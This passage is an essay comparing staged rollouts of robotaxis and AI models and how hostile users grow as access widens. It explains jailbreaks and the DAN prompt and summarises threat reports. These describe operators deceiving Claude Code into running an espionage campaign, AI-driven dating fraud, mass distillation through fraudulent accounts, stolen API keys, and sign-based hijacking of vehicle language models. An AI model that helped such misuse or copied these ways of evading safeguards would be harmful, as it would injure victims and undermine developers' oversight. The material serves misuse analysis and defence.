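# Hostile users in AI rollouts compared with robotaxi rollouts

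## What changes when a robotaxi service or an AI model reaches more people?

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. A large AI model, such as the one behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, is a program that answers written requests and increasingly carries out tasks on a computer. Companies usually release both in stages, starting with a small group or area and then moving to a larger one. Mistakes do less harm in a small stage, and the small stage is supposed to show what will happen in the larger one.

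That works only if the larger stage resembles the smaller one. The worry with AI models is that some of the new users will want to use the model to hurt people, whereas a company that picked its first users by hand probably picked few such people, if any.

### How a driverless service grows

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, expands mostly by adding districts. In October 2026 Waymo (2026) announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five cities, all within a week. In Los Angeles this extended a 210-square-mile zone to Torrance, El Segundo and Manhattan Beach but still not to the main airport, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Within a new city Waymo admits riders gradually and later opens to anyone who downloads the app, as it did in San Antonio, San Diego and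 Tampa that month. It also limits access by age. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that riders aged 13 to 17 can travel alone in eight cities if a parent links their account. Services can also extend their hours. Tesla, a smaller rival, moved its closing time in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m., and its chief executive Elon Musk said it didn't run later because pets are hard to see in the dark, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*. Fleet size limits all of these expansions. Waymo's recent recall filings cover 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

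Robotaxi services also need permits to expand. In California, the state's Public Utilities Commission governs expansion into new cities, and San Diego's council has voted to ask for some of that power. The commission approved a large expansion in August 2026. Waymo's reported area then grew from five counties to 18, though Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reads the new map more as a statement of intent than as a measure of growth. Regulators can also shrink a service. After Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes in October and November, California's motor vehicle department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped all highway trips.

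### How access to an AI model grows

An AI developer expands access by groups of people rather than by area. Employees test the model first, then vetted partners, then paying customers, then the public. Google plans to give its strongest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected cybersecurity experts before a wider release, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. OpenAI took later steps in December 2026 with Dots, an agent that works through tasks on a computer by itself. It extended Dots to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan and to Plus and Pro subscribers in Europe, who previously had no access, the Russian trade outlet Sostav reports in *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн*.

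The order of release stages varies. ChatGPT opened to the public as a free research preview on 30 November 2022, and the paid plan and access for outside developers came months later, according to Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events*. Plugins, which connected the chatbot to outside services, had their own early test version in spring 2023 before Plus subscribers got more than 200 of them in May. A product can therefore be fully public while access to its riskier features is still restricted.

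An AI model can also reach more people faster than a robotaxi service can. A robotaxi company has to build cars and bring them to a city, while an AI developer with enough computing capacity can open access to everyone overnight. ChatGPT had a million users five days after launch, while Waymo needed ten years for its first 10 million autonomous miles, as Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The comparison is loose because users and miles are different units.

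### The terms

A *trusted stage* is a period when only invited or vetted people or organisations may use a system, such as when cybersecurity experts had access to Carbon. *Broad release* means opening a system to anyone who signs up or pays, as happened with ChatGPT on the day it launched.

*Exposure* is the amount and kind of use a system gets, and it can be measured in miles, users, queries or hours. The choice of unit matters. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. All of those miles are relevant to studying how other drivers treat the cars, but none are relevant to studying passengers.

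The *hostile share* is the fraction of users, or of people a vehicle meets, who are trying to cause harm or defeat the system. If 3 of every 10,000 people who open an account plan to use it for scams, and the rest are harmless, the hostile share is 0.03%.

*Misuse* is the use of a working system for a harmful or forbidden purpose, such as when a fraudster has a model write a thousand fake bank letters. The *misuse rate* is misuse per user, per query or per session, and it means little unless the denominator is stated. Suppose 1,000 people send 10,000 queries in a day, and one of them sends 500 queries for a fraud. The misuse rate is then 0.1% per user and 5% per query.

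*Safeguards* are the training, filters, access rules and monitoring meant to prevent misuse of a model. One example is a *safety classifier*, a smaller automated system that blocks requests or answers it rates as dangerous, such as a recipe for a nerve agent.

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, such as asking for forbidden instructions as lines in a play. A *narrow jailbreak* unlocks one specific behaviour, such as a phrasing that gets the model to write a threatening letter but fails for everything else. A *universal jailbreak* unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, such as a block of text that gets the model to answer any question about biological weapons pasted after it. Universal jailbreaks are more worrying because one skilled person can find one and thousands of unskilled people can copy it.

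A *red team* is a group of people hired or invited to attack a system so that the developer learns of its weaknesses before others do. A company might pay twenty outsiders to spend a month trying to get weapons instructions out of a new model.

### Attacking a system and misusing it

Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that, according to police, one man has egged Waymo's cars around 30 times since its driverless service began in Denver in September, and has also blocked them with his Toyota and with traffic cones. Elsewhere, people have smashed Waymo cars and set them on fire. These attacks target the system itself, in this case the car, and most of the harm falls on the company and any passenger inside.

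When someone misuses an AI model, the system works properly, so no malfunction alerts anyone. A fraudster who asks for a letter from a fake bank gets a good letter, and the victim may never have dealt with the AI company at all. A burnt robotaxi is hard to miss, but one fraudulent request among millions of ordinary ones looks much like the rest.

A jailbreak is an attack on the safeguards, usually meant to misuse the model, so it belongs partly to each category. But plenty of misuse needs no jailbreak because the request looks innocent. For example, a swindler can ask for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, just as a small business would.

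A robotaxi passenger has far fewer ways to misuse the service than the user of an AI model. He picks a destination inside the service area, and the software controls the steering, speed and braking. Ordinary use of the app gives him no way to make the car follow someone or drive into a crowd. He could carry stolen goods or leave the scene of a burglary, but he could do that in any taxi, and he would be limited to one trip at a time in a vehicle covered in cameras. An AI model takes instructions from its user on nearly any subject. This ability makes the product worth paying for, but it also lets the model follow harmful instructions, which a user can repeat thousands of times with a short script.

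One exception on the robotaxi side is someone who breaks into a fleet's software. They might in principle direct many cars at once, which would be both an attack and misuse, and very serious. But they don't need to be a rider, and opening the service in Torrance gives them little that they lacked before.

### Current scale

Waymo's safety page lists 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles without a human driver, in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. News stories from December still give the outdated June total of 270 million, with another 4 million a week. In late October, Alphabet's chief executive Sundar Pichai put the total above 300 million, according to the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体 (2026), in *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*. The weekly figure looks sound, since Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, already gave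 more than 4 million a week in June, and the growth from 220 million miles in March to 271.3 million in June works out to almost exactly that rate. If the pace has merely held, the total in early December is near 360 million, though Waymo has published no such count. The service runs in 15 US cities, and Waymo lists 15 more as next, as Hong (2026) notes in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*.

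ChatGPT passed 1 billion weekly users in August 2026 and 1.2 billion by late September, according to OpenAI figures reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) that at a press briefing in December, OpenAI still put the total at "more than 1.2 billion" and said that over 100 million customers pay. That means roughly one user in twelve pays. Three years earlier, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users.

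These counts all come from the companies themselves. At ChatGPT's size, even a tiny hostile share is a lot of people. If one user in 100,000 were hostile, a rate invented here to show the scale, that would be 12,000 people every week.

### The claim to test

As a robotaxi service expands, it arguably meets more of the same traffic, whereas wider access to an AI model brings in different people. If so, the record of a small robotaxi stage carries over fairly well to a larger one, but the record of a small AI stage may provide almost no evidence about later misuse.

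Waymo's crash data give some support to the robotaxi half of the comparison. Its cars had between 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin and 0.86 in Los Angeles, with Phoenix, San Francisco and Atlanta in between, so the rate in any one of these cities would have predicted the rate in any other to within a factor of two. The human benchmark that Waymo uses varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Total crashes can still rise as the service grows. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025 as it put more cars on the road, but the company's crashes per million miles have fallen from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six this year, according to the Los Angeles Times. A forecast based on the older rate would therefore have been much too high.

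These numbers cover crashes, though, and most crashes involve nobody hostile. They also come from the places where the cars already drive, a limit that Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at UC Berkeley, stresses in the same article. The closed-lane failures came with freeway driving, and a police officer directing traffic by hand led to a collision in May. New kinds of road can evidently cause unexpected problems even when nobody is hostile. Hostility may also vary from place to place, so "the same traffic" is at best an approximation. Some residents of Santa Monica have obstructed Waymo's cars in a dispute over charging stations, and the Denver eggings began in the month the service opened.

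The claim about AI also needs narrowing. When ChatGPT went from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users, the newcomers were probably much like the existing users, since anyone who wanted to misuse it could have signed up years before. The mix of users should change most sharply when a model moves from a trusted stage to broad release, and perhaps again when a new capability, such as an agent, attracts criminals who had ignored the product. Even the trusted stage can include hostile users, because vetting is imperfect and a partner organisation can employ a thief.

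A trusted stage may reveal little about misuse, because the people most likely to commit it are mostly absent. How fast exploits appear once those people arrive depends partly on the *effort to jailbreak*, the hours or money a skilled attacker needs to get past the safeguards, such as 40 hours of trial and error. The damage also depends on the *detection lag*, the time between the first misuse and the developer noticing it. A developer that notices fraud within a day might safely learn about misuse from the broad release itself, even if the trusted stage taught it nothing. It could not do so safely if it took three months to notice and strangers could copy the exploit in an afternoon.

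## How hostile is the traffic that robotaxis meet?

Crash reports are the fullest public record of what happens to robotaxis, because the companies have to file them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* draws on dozens of the reports that Waymo sent to the federal road safety regulator between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. It focuses on 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and half of those happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. One crash looks deliberate. An SUV driver cut off a Waymo, backed into it once it had stopped, then pulled forward and backed into it again.

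One deliberate crash among the 78 serious ones is about 1.3%. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in those seven months, which puts the rate below one deliberate serious crash per 100 million miles. With only one such crash, the share is uncertain. Treating the 78 crashes as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 7%. The reports also describe movements but not motives, so a driver who swerved at a Waymo out of spite might look careless. But even at 7%, nearly all of these serious crashes were accidents, which is consistent with the phrase "mostly benign".

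Crash reports leave out most hostility, however. According to IIHS, a research institute that American car insurers fund, California has since 2014 required companies testing driverless cars to report any crash that causes death, injury or property damage, and a federal rule has covered crashes nationwide since 2021. But slashing a robotaxi's tyres or setting it on fire isn't a crash, and trapping it may not even cause damage. So the 1.3% is the hostile share of serious crashes, and the hostile share of all the people a car meets could be quite different. News stories, police files and lawsuits cover some of the missing incidents, though mostly ones that somebody filmed.

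### Stopping a car

In July 2023 the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video on how to disable a robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, describes the campaign against Waymo and its rival Cruise, which General Motors then owned. *Coning* works because the car's software registers the cone as a traffic obstacle, according to Futurism's *End of the Road*, and the car won't drive into an obstacle. Without a human driver to remove the cone, the robotaxi has to wait for somebody else to do it.

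The activists objected to expansion in particular, and posted the video before a vote on allowing more driverless cars in the city. In Gazetteer SF's *The robotaxis are scared*, members of the group said that the cars draw investment away from public transport and film people in the street. The plan to expand was one of the reasons for the hostility, which complicates the idea that a larger service simply meets more of the same traffic.

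The weakness was public knowledge before the activists used it. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), a study of how attackers could exploit over-cautious driving software, cites a Waymo that got stuck for more than ten minutes at cones that didn't block its road and hadn't been put there to trap it. The car called remote operators for help twice, which made things worse, and a road crew eventually had to come. Human drivers exploit caution too. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports an online experiment in which people took the right of way from a self-driving car because they could. When the car adapted its driving to punish them, repeat bullying fell significantly. The experiment used a simplified driving game, however, and a real car can't safely punish anyone.

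Stopping a robotaxi with passengers inside can frighten them, which makes it more serious than the nuisance of coning an empty one. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes and screamed at the three people inside for "giving money to a robot", according to the local news site SFist, citing the New York Times. The passengers called Waymo's support line, where staff told them to stay in the car and didn't move it. The car drove off only when the man stepped far enough away. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* records a worse case from 9 May. Two men stopped a Waymo in the same city, one of them holding its bumper, and they smashed its windows and climbed on it while remote staff refused the passenger's pleas to move the car.

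These attacks exploit the rule that the car mustn't move when a person is too close. Waymo could loosen the rule, and SFist notes that its cars already drive somewhat more assertively than they did at first. But a car that pushes past an attacker might also push past a confused pedestrian. Stopping can be dangerous even when nobody is hostile. Understanding AI found that Waymo's mistakes in serious crashes were almost always overly cautious ones, such as stopping on a freeway just past an entrance ramp.

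### Damaging a car

People were attacking Waymo's cars before the company had much of a public service. 9to5Google's *Unhappy Arizona residents slashing Waymo tires, derailing self-driving cars, more* counts at least 21 attacks on test cars around Phoenix from 2017 to late 2018. People threw rocks and slashed tyres, and one man used a handgun to threaten a safety driver, the employee who sat behind the wheel in case the software failed. One Jeep tried to run Waymo's vans off the road six times. Stern's *People Are Attacking Driverless Waymo Vehicles in Tempe, Too* reports from police files that someone in a Toyota tried the same thing in Tempe, a neighbouring city, two days after an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian there. The man with the handgun cited that death, so at least some of the hostility was a reaction to an accident involving another company's car.

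Waymo and its safety drivers mostly avoided the police in these years. They didn't press charges in the cases 9to5Google describes, and they waited four days to report one incident. Police files from 2020 show the same reluctance. After a man threw eggs at several vans, the safety drivers didn't want officers to contact them, according to Jalopnik's *The Good People Of Phoenix Are Egging The Self-Driving Google Cars*. Early police figures are therefore probably too low.

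Waymo later became more willing to sue. In July 2024 it sued a San Francisco resident whom it accused of slashing the tyres of 19 cars in three days, some with passengers inside, at a cost of nearly $22,000. It also sued an Oakland man for allegedly ramming one of its cars twice with his Tesla. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* (2024) describes both lawsuits and quotes Waymo's view that attacks on its cars are "exceedingly rare" among hundreds of thousands of monthly trips. That could well be true, but Waymo did not say how many attacks there were.

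The most destructive attacks have involved crowds. On 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded an empty Waymo, broke its windows and threw in a firework, which burned out the car. Mollman (2024), in *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi*, couldn't tell whether the crowd resented robotaxis or had just got out of hand. In June 2025, protesters against immigration raids in Los Angeles damaged at least six Waymos and burned some of them. Each car cost an estimated $150,000 to $200,000, according to Mathews (2025), in *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*. Mathews leaves open whether protesters sought out the cars or just found them in the way. No rider was hurt in either city.

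Waymo responded in Los Angeles by taking its cars out of downtown. Gazetteer SF reports that it also suspended service in large parts of central San Francisco during protests that month, and that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, withdrew its test cars from the protest areas. Robotaxi operators can do this within hours. AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) describes a similar withdrawal, made for unrelated reasons in November 2026. Withdrawing protects cars and riders, but it also removes the most hostile streets from the record, so a low rate of attacks per mile partly reflects where the company chose not to drive.

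### One man in Denver

The man who repeatedly egged Waymo cars in Denver shows how much one person can change a city's figures. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that a Waymo investigator told police of about 30 attacks. Waymo runs just over 100 vehicles there, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, which cites the New York Times. At least one attack happened with a passenger inside, who said he felt more shocked than scared.

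Waymo's roughly 4,500 cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or about 900 miles each. If Denver's cars drive as much as the average, they covered about a million miles between the September launch and late November. By this rough calculation, one man's attacks would come to around 30 per million miles, at least five times the rate at which Waymo now reports crashes of any kind. He is one person in a city of roughly 700,000, so hostile incidents can be more common than crashes even when only a tiny share of the population is hostile.

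His 30 attacks show that Denver had at least one person with the will and the time to carry them out, but they aren't 30 independent pieces of evidence about the city. If he had lived elsewhere, the same launch might have looked almost peaceful. A company that opened in one quiet city and used its attack rate there to predict the rate in the next ten could therefore be badly wrong, even if it had driven enough miles to estimate its ordinary crash rate quite well. If Waymo's accusation is right, San Francisco's tyre slashings were similarly concentrated, with one person damaging 19 cars.

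### Do hostile acts rise faster than miles?

No public data shows how hostile the traffic that robotaxis meet is. Measuring that would require a list of hostile acts, defined the same way each year, and the miles driven in the same places. Neither Waymo nor any regulator publishes this. The 21 Arizona attacks cover almost two years and all known attackers, while the 30 in Denver cover about three months and a single man, so any difference in attacks per mile would mostly reflect how the attacks were counted.

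The Denver case also shows that incident counts can depend heavily on the source. Waymo's investigators recorded about 30 incidents but, with the company's authorisation, reported seven to the police, so a count based on police reports would have missed about three-quarters of them. Waymo evidently has better data than the public, at least on this suspect, and could presumably publish a national figure.

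Attacks per mile could fall or rise as robotaxi fleets grow. A man who throws eggs at robotaxis has limited time, so doubling Denver's fleet wouldn't double his attacks, and the rate per mile might fall. But when a service enters a new city, its cars may meet new attackers there. Resentment may also grow with the service. The Denver suspect's car belongs to a fleet that leases vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing company that competes with Waymo for passengers. Jalopnik suggests that lost income explains his anger, though nobody has confirmed his motive. If Jalopnik is right, adding robotaxis would give more drivers the same grievance.

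Seeing more dramatic incidents in the news doesn't show whether robotaxis are attacked more often per mile. Waymo's service has grown enormously since 2018, and more passengers with phones now ride in more cities, so a constant rate of attacks per mile would still produce many more videos.

### Deceiving the sensors

Everything described so far happened on public roads. Researchers have also shown subtler ways to interfere with automated cars, mostly by making the software misread its surroundings.

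Attacks on road-sign recognition have had mixed results. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested known attacks on the sign-reading systems of commercial cars. Some worked every time against a particular function, but the overall success rate was much lower. One likely reason is that many of these systems store the locations of signs they have detected, which changes what it takes to fool them. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested altered signs on production cars and reported success in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. Success meant that the car's display showed the wrong sign. Making a robotaxi drive dangerously would be harder, since it also uses detailed maps and other sensors.

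Other work targets lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) claims the first attack to mislead a moving lidar-equipped robot about its own position. According to *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a false lidar reading could make a car brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, traces how such errors can pass from perception to route planning and end in a collision. Cars that use language models to interpret a scene may also be vulnerable to misleading written signs. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used such signs to hijack these systems' instructions, in tests that included a real robotic vehicle.

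The researchers were testing equipment they controlled, and there seems to be no public report of anyone using such a method against a robotaxi in passenger service. That is probably largely because misleading a lidar takes equipment and expertise, while someone who only wants to stop the car can use a cone. The research matters more for the risk from someone who wants to cause a crash. The lack of reported attacks so far is weak evidence about that risk, because a single attacker could cause a crash.

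### Reaching many cars at once

A person with a cone or a carton of eggs can target only one car at a time, but in July 2025, 50 people in San Francisco targeted many at once without touching any. They met at dusk on a dead-end street, each ordered a Waymo at the same moment, and didn't get in. Waymo charged each of them $5, according to SFist's *50 Waymos sent to dead end SF street in pranksters DDOS attack* (2025), so the prank cost $250 in total. Hong (2026) reports in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos* that the pile-up led the company to disable rides until the next morning.

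The organiser, Riley Walz, called it a DDoS (distributed denial of service), which normally means flooding a website with so many requests that it stops working. His version needed only the ordinary app, so it is one of the few cases in which customers, rather than passers-by, used the service to disrupt it. A trial with a few hand-picked riders probably would not have revealed the problem, because it would not have had 50 people who wanted to try this and might not have had 50 cars to send.

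A break-in to the fleet's software could do far more harm. Nobody is publicly known to have taken over a robotaxi fleet, but an accident in China suggests how much harm an attacker could do just by stopping the cars. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). There were some collisions but no reported injuries. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that police blamed a "system failure". Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) calls it the second mass robotaxi failure in under four months and points to the central computer systems that all the cars depend on.

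Outsiders can't easily judge how hard it would be to break into a robotaxi's systems. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) covers about 650 security flaws in internet-connected cars. Nearly half were outside the vehicle, and 245 were in the online platforms that handle tasks such as remote control and software updates. The study covers connected cars generally, so it can't show how secure Waymo is, but it suggests that an attacker might do better to target the company's servers than any one car.

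American politicians have focused on remote staff. Waymo has about 70 people on duty at any time to assist some 3,000 cars (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Some of these staff work overseas. Senator Ed Markey warned in a letter that hostile actors who seized an overseas centre might gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" (MLex, *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators*, 2026). Waymo's Mauricio Peña told a Senate hearing that nobody can hack into a car and drive it remotely (SecureWorld, *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns*).

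Waymo's account of its remote staff partly supports him. In Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company says that these workers have never driven its cars on American roads, and that some US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph but have done so only in training. If this is accurate, an intruder at one of their desks couldn't send thousands of cars speeding through a city. The intruder might still be able to confuse or stall the cars, and Waymo's statement doesn't cover an attack on the software updates that every car receives.

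In a staged rollout, the risk of a break-in differs from the risk of vandalism because every added car makes a successful break-in worse. The small stage could run for years without an incident and still provide almost no evidence about the danger at full size.

### Why most people leave the cars alone

Anyone who attacks a robotaxi without hacking its software has to be there in person. Even the Denver man, who seems unusually committed, manages only two or three attacks a week, and each time he has to drive out, come across a car and run some risk that a bystander or police officer sees him. International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo* describes a man who climbed onto a Waymo at a busy crossing in East Hollywood in 2026 and tore parts off it until officers pulled him down and arrested him.

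The cars also record what happens around them. After five people on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles, one rider told the New York Times that he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, partly because of the cameras. Recording can also deter passengers from misbehaving. International Business Times mentions two 15-year-olds whom police detained after Waymo reported suspected drinking and the firing of a toy gun from inside a car.

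But cameras only help if someone acts on the footage. The police have pictures of the Denver man and his car, but press reports in late November still said he was unidentified. The district attorney's office saw no crime because the eggs had done no damage, although Waymo puts its cleaning and related costs at about $2,000. The office is still collecting evidence. In another case, a thief used a Waymo as his getaway car, and its 29 cameras didn't help the police find him, according to Carscoops' *A Thief’s Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026).

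The strongest restraint on attacking robotaxis may be that there's so little to gain. Nobody makes money by egging or burning a Waymo, which rules out almost everyone who commits crimes for money. The remaining attackers are people with a grievance, people showing off and people caught up in a crowd, who are few at most times and places. Criminals could gain a motive if someone found a way to extort a robotaxi company by threatening to freeze its fleet, since the ransom would grow with every car the company added.

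## Who turns up when an AI model is opened to everyone?

People who misuse an AI model can gain from it, unlike people who attack a robotaxi, because the model can save a fraudster or a spy months of work. Most public knowledge about hostile users comes from threat reports, in which AI developers describe accounts they have banned for misuse. One of the fullest is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, warns that the report's cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found.

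### Hobbyists, researchers and ordinary users

Hobbyists look for jailbreaks for fun, for reputation, or because they dislike being refused, and many post what they find. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in 2022, Reddit users were sharing a prompt called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", and rewriting it as OpenAI blocked older versions. Someone who only wants to make a chatbot swear does little harm, but if they post the jailbreak, the harm depends mostly on who else reads it.

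Security researchers look for the same weaknesses as attackers so that developers can fix them. Some earn bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws. A developer can't easily tell researchers from attackers, because both send requests that the model should refuse, and one person can be both. A thief in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Attackers also abuse access reserved for researchers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up programmes among the routes people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts.

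Ordinary users sign up for something harmless and later drift into forbidden uses, often because a new feature makes them easy. Many of the people who used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026 were probably in this group. Professionals can drift too, and months of innocent use evidently don't show that an account is safe. Anthropic describes a small team of Russian freelancers who opened nine accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. In mid-May 2026 the team began using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones, which they designed to pick targets, including people, and detonate without human approval.

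### Fraudsters and spammers

Fraudsters mostly use AI models to write, translate and keep conversations going with many victims at once. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another network that posed as a dating agency to entrap young men in Indonesia, using ChatGPT and an automated chatbot. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that a scam operation in the Cambodian town of Poipet used romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls.

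The largest fraud in Anthropic's September report came from an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. About three-quarters of the profiles that users saw were AI characters. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 such characters, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or around 90 messages per person. The studio paid people to handle the video calls that Claude couldn't make, to reassure suspicious users.

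### State-linked groups

State-linked groups want intelligence, influence or weapons, and they have the staff and money to keep trying. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

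The group's human operators chose the targets, approved the main steps, and left most of the rest to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one break-in it describes, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The operators had lied to the model about who they were, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took.

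Later cases show a wider range of aims. A group whose methods resemble those of the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. In northern Yemen, a cell used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests, and the cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) mentions a China-linked spying group that tried to use Google's model, Gemini, to automate the early stages of a break-in.

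Other state-linked groups try to sway opinion. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. One cluster posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI thinks the people running it worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, so a "state-linked" group can be a contractor rather than a spy agency.

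### Competitors who copy a model

An AI developer can improve its own model by training it on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to do it with Claude. Copying Claude this way takes a huge number of exchanges, each a prompt and its answer. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

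The campaigns that Anthropic reported in September were much larger. It accused seven Chinese companies and gave exchange counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure |
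| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

These exchanges total about 190 million. Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, or roughly 850 per account, far more than a person could plausibly type. This much traffic from only five companies could noticeably raise the share of queries that are misuse while hardly changing the share of users who misuse the model.

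These are accusations by a competitor, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports them as allegations. Anthropic campaigns for limits on chip exports to China and cites the copying as a reason for those limits. It says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses and account data, and that other companies confirmed the findings in some cases, but outsiders can't check most of this. But Google reports the same kind of attack on its own models, including one that used more than 100 million prompts, according to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026). So mass copying is probably real and common, even if some of the counts or names are wrong.

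Anthropic saw no copying attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. If it had relied on its experience with those models, it would have had no warning of the campaigns against its public ones.

### Sellers of access

Resellers sell access to people whom a developer has banned or doesn't serve. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse customers in China, for example, which creates a large market. Resellers open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen payment cards, then pass their customers' requests through those accounts. Anthropic says one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy its model with unrelated ones, which made the copying harder to spot.

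Other people steal access from paying customers. Google calls this LLMjacking, after "large language model", the technical name for systems like ChatGPT. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole the digital keys that companies use to connect their software to AI models. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In Anthropic's systems, this traffic would at first have appeared to come from a legitimate business.

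Resale and theft make the hostile share hard to measure, because an account no longer corresponds to one person. One account in Anthropic's report served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory. The others may have been harmless. Counting the account as one hostile user could therefore overstate or understate the hostile share.

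### How common is misuse?

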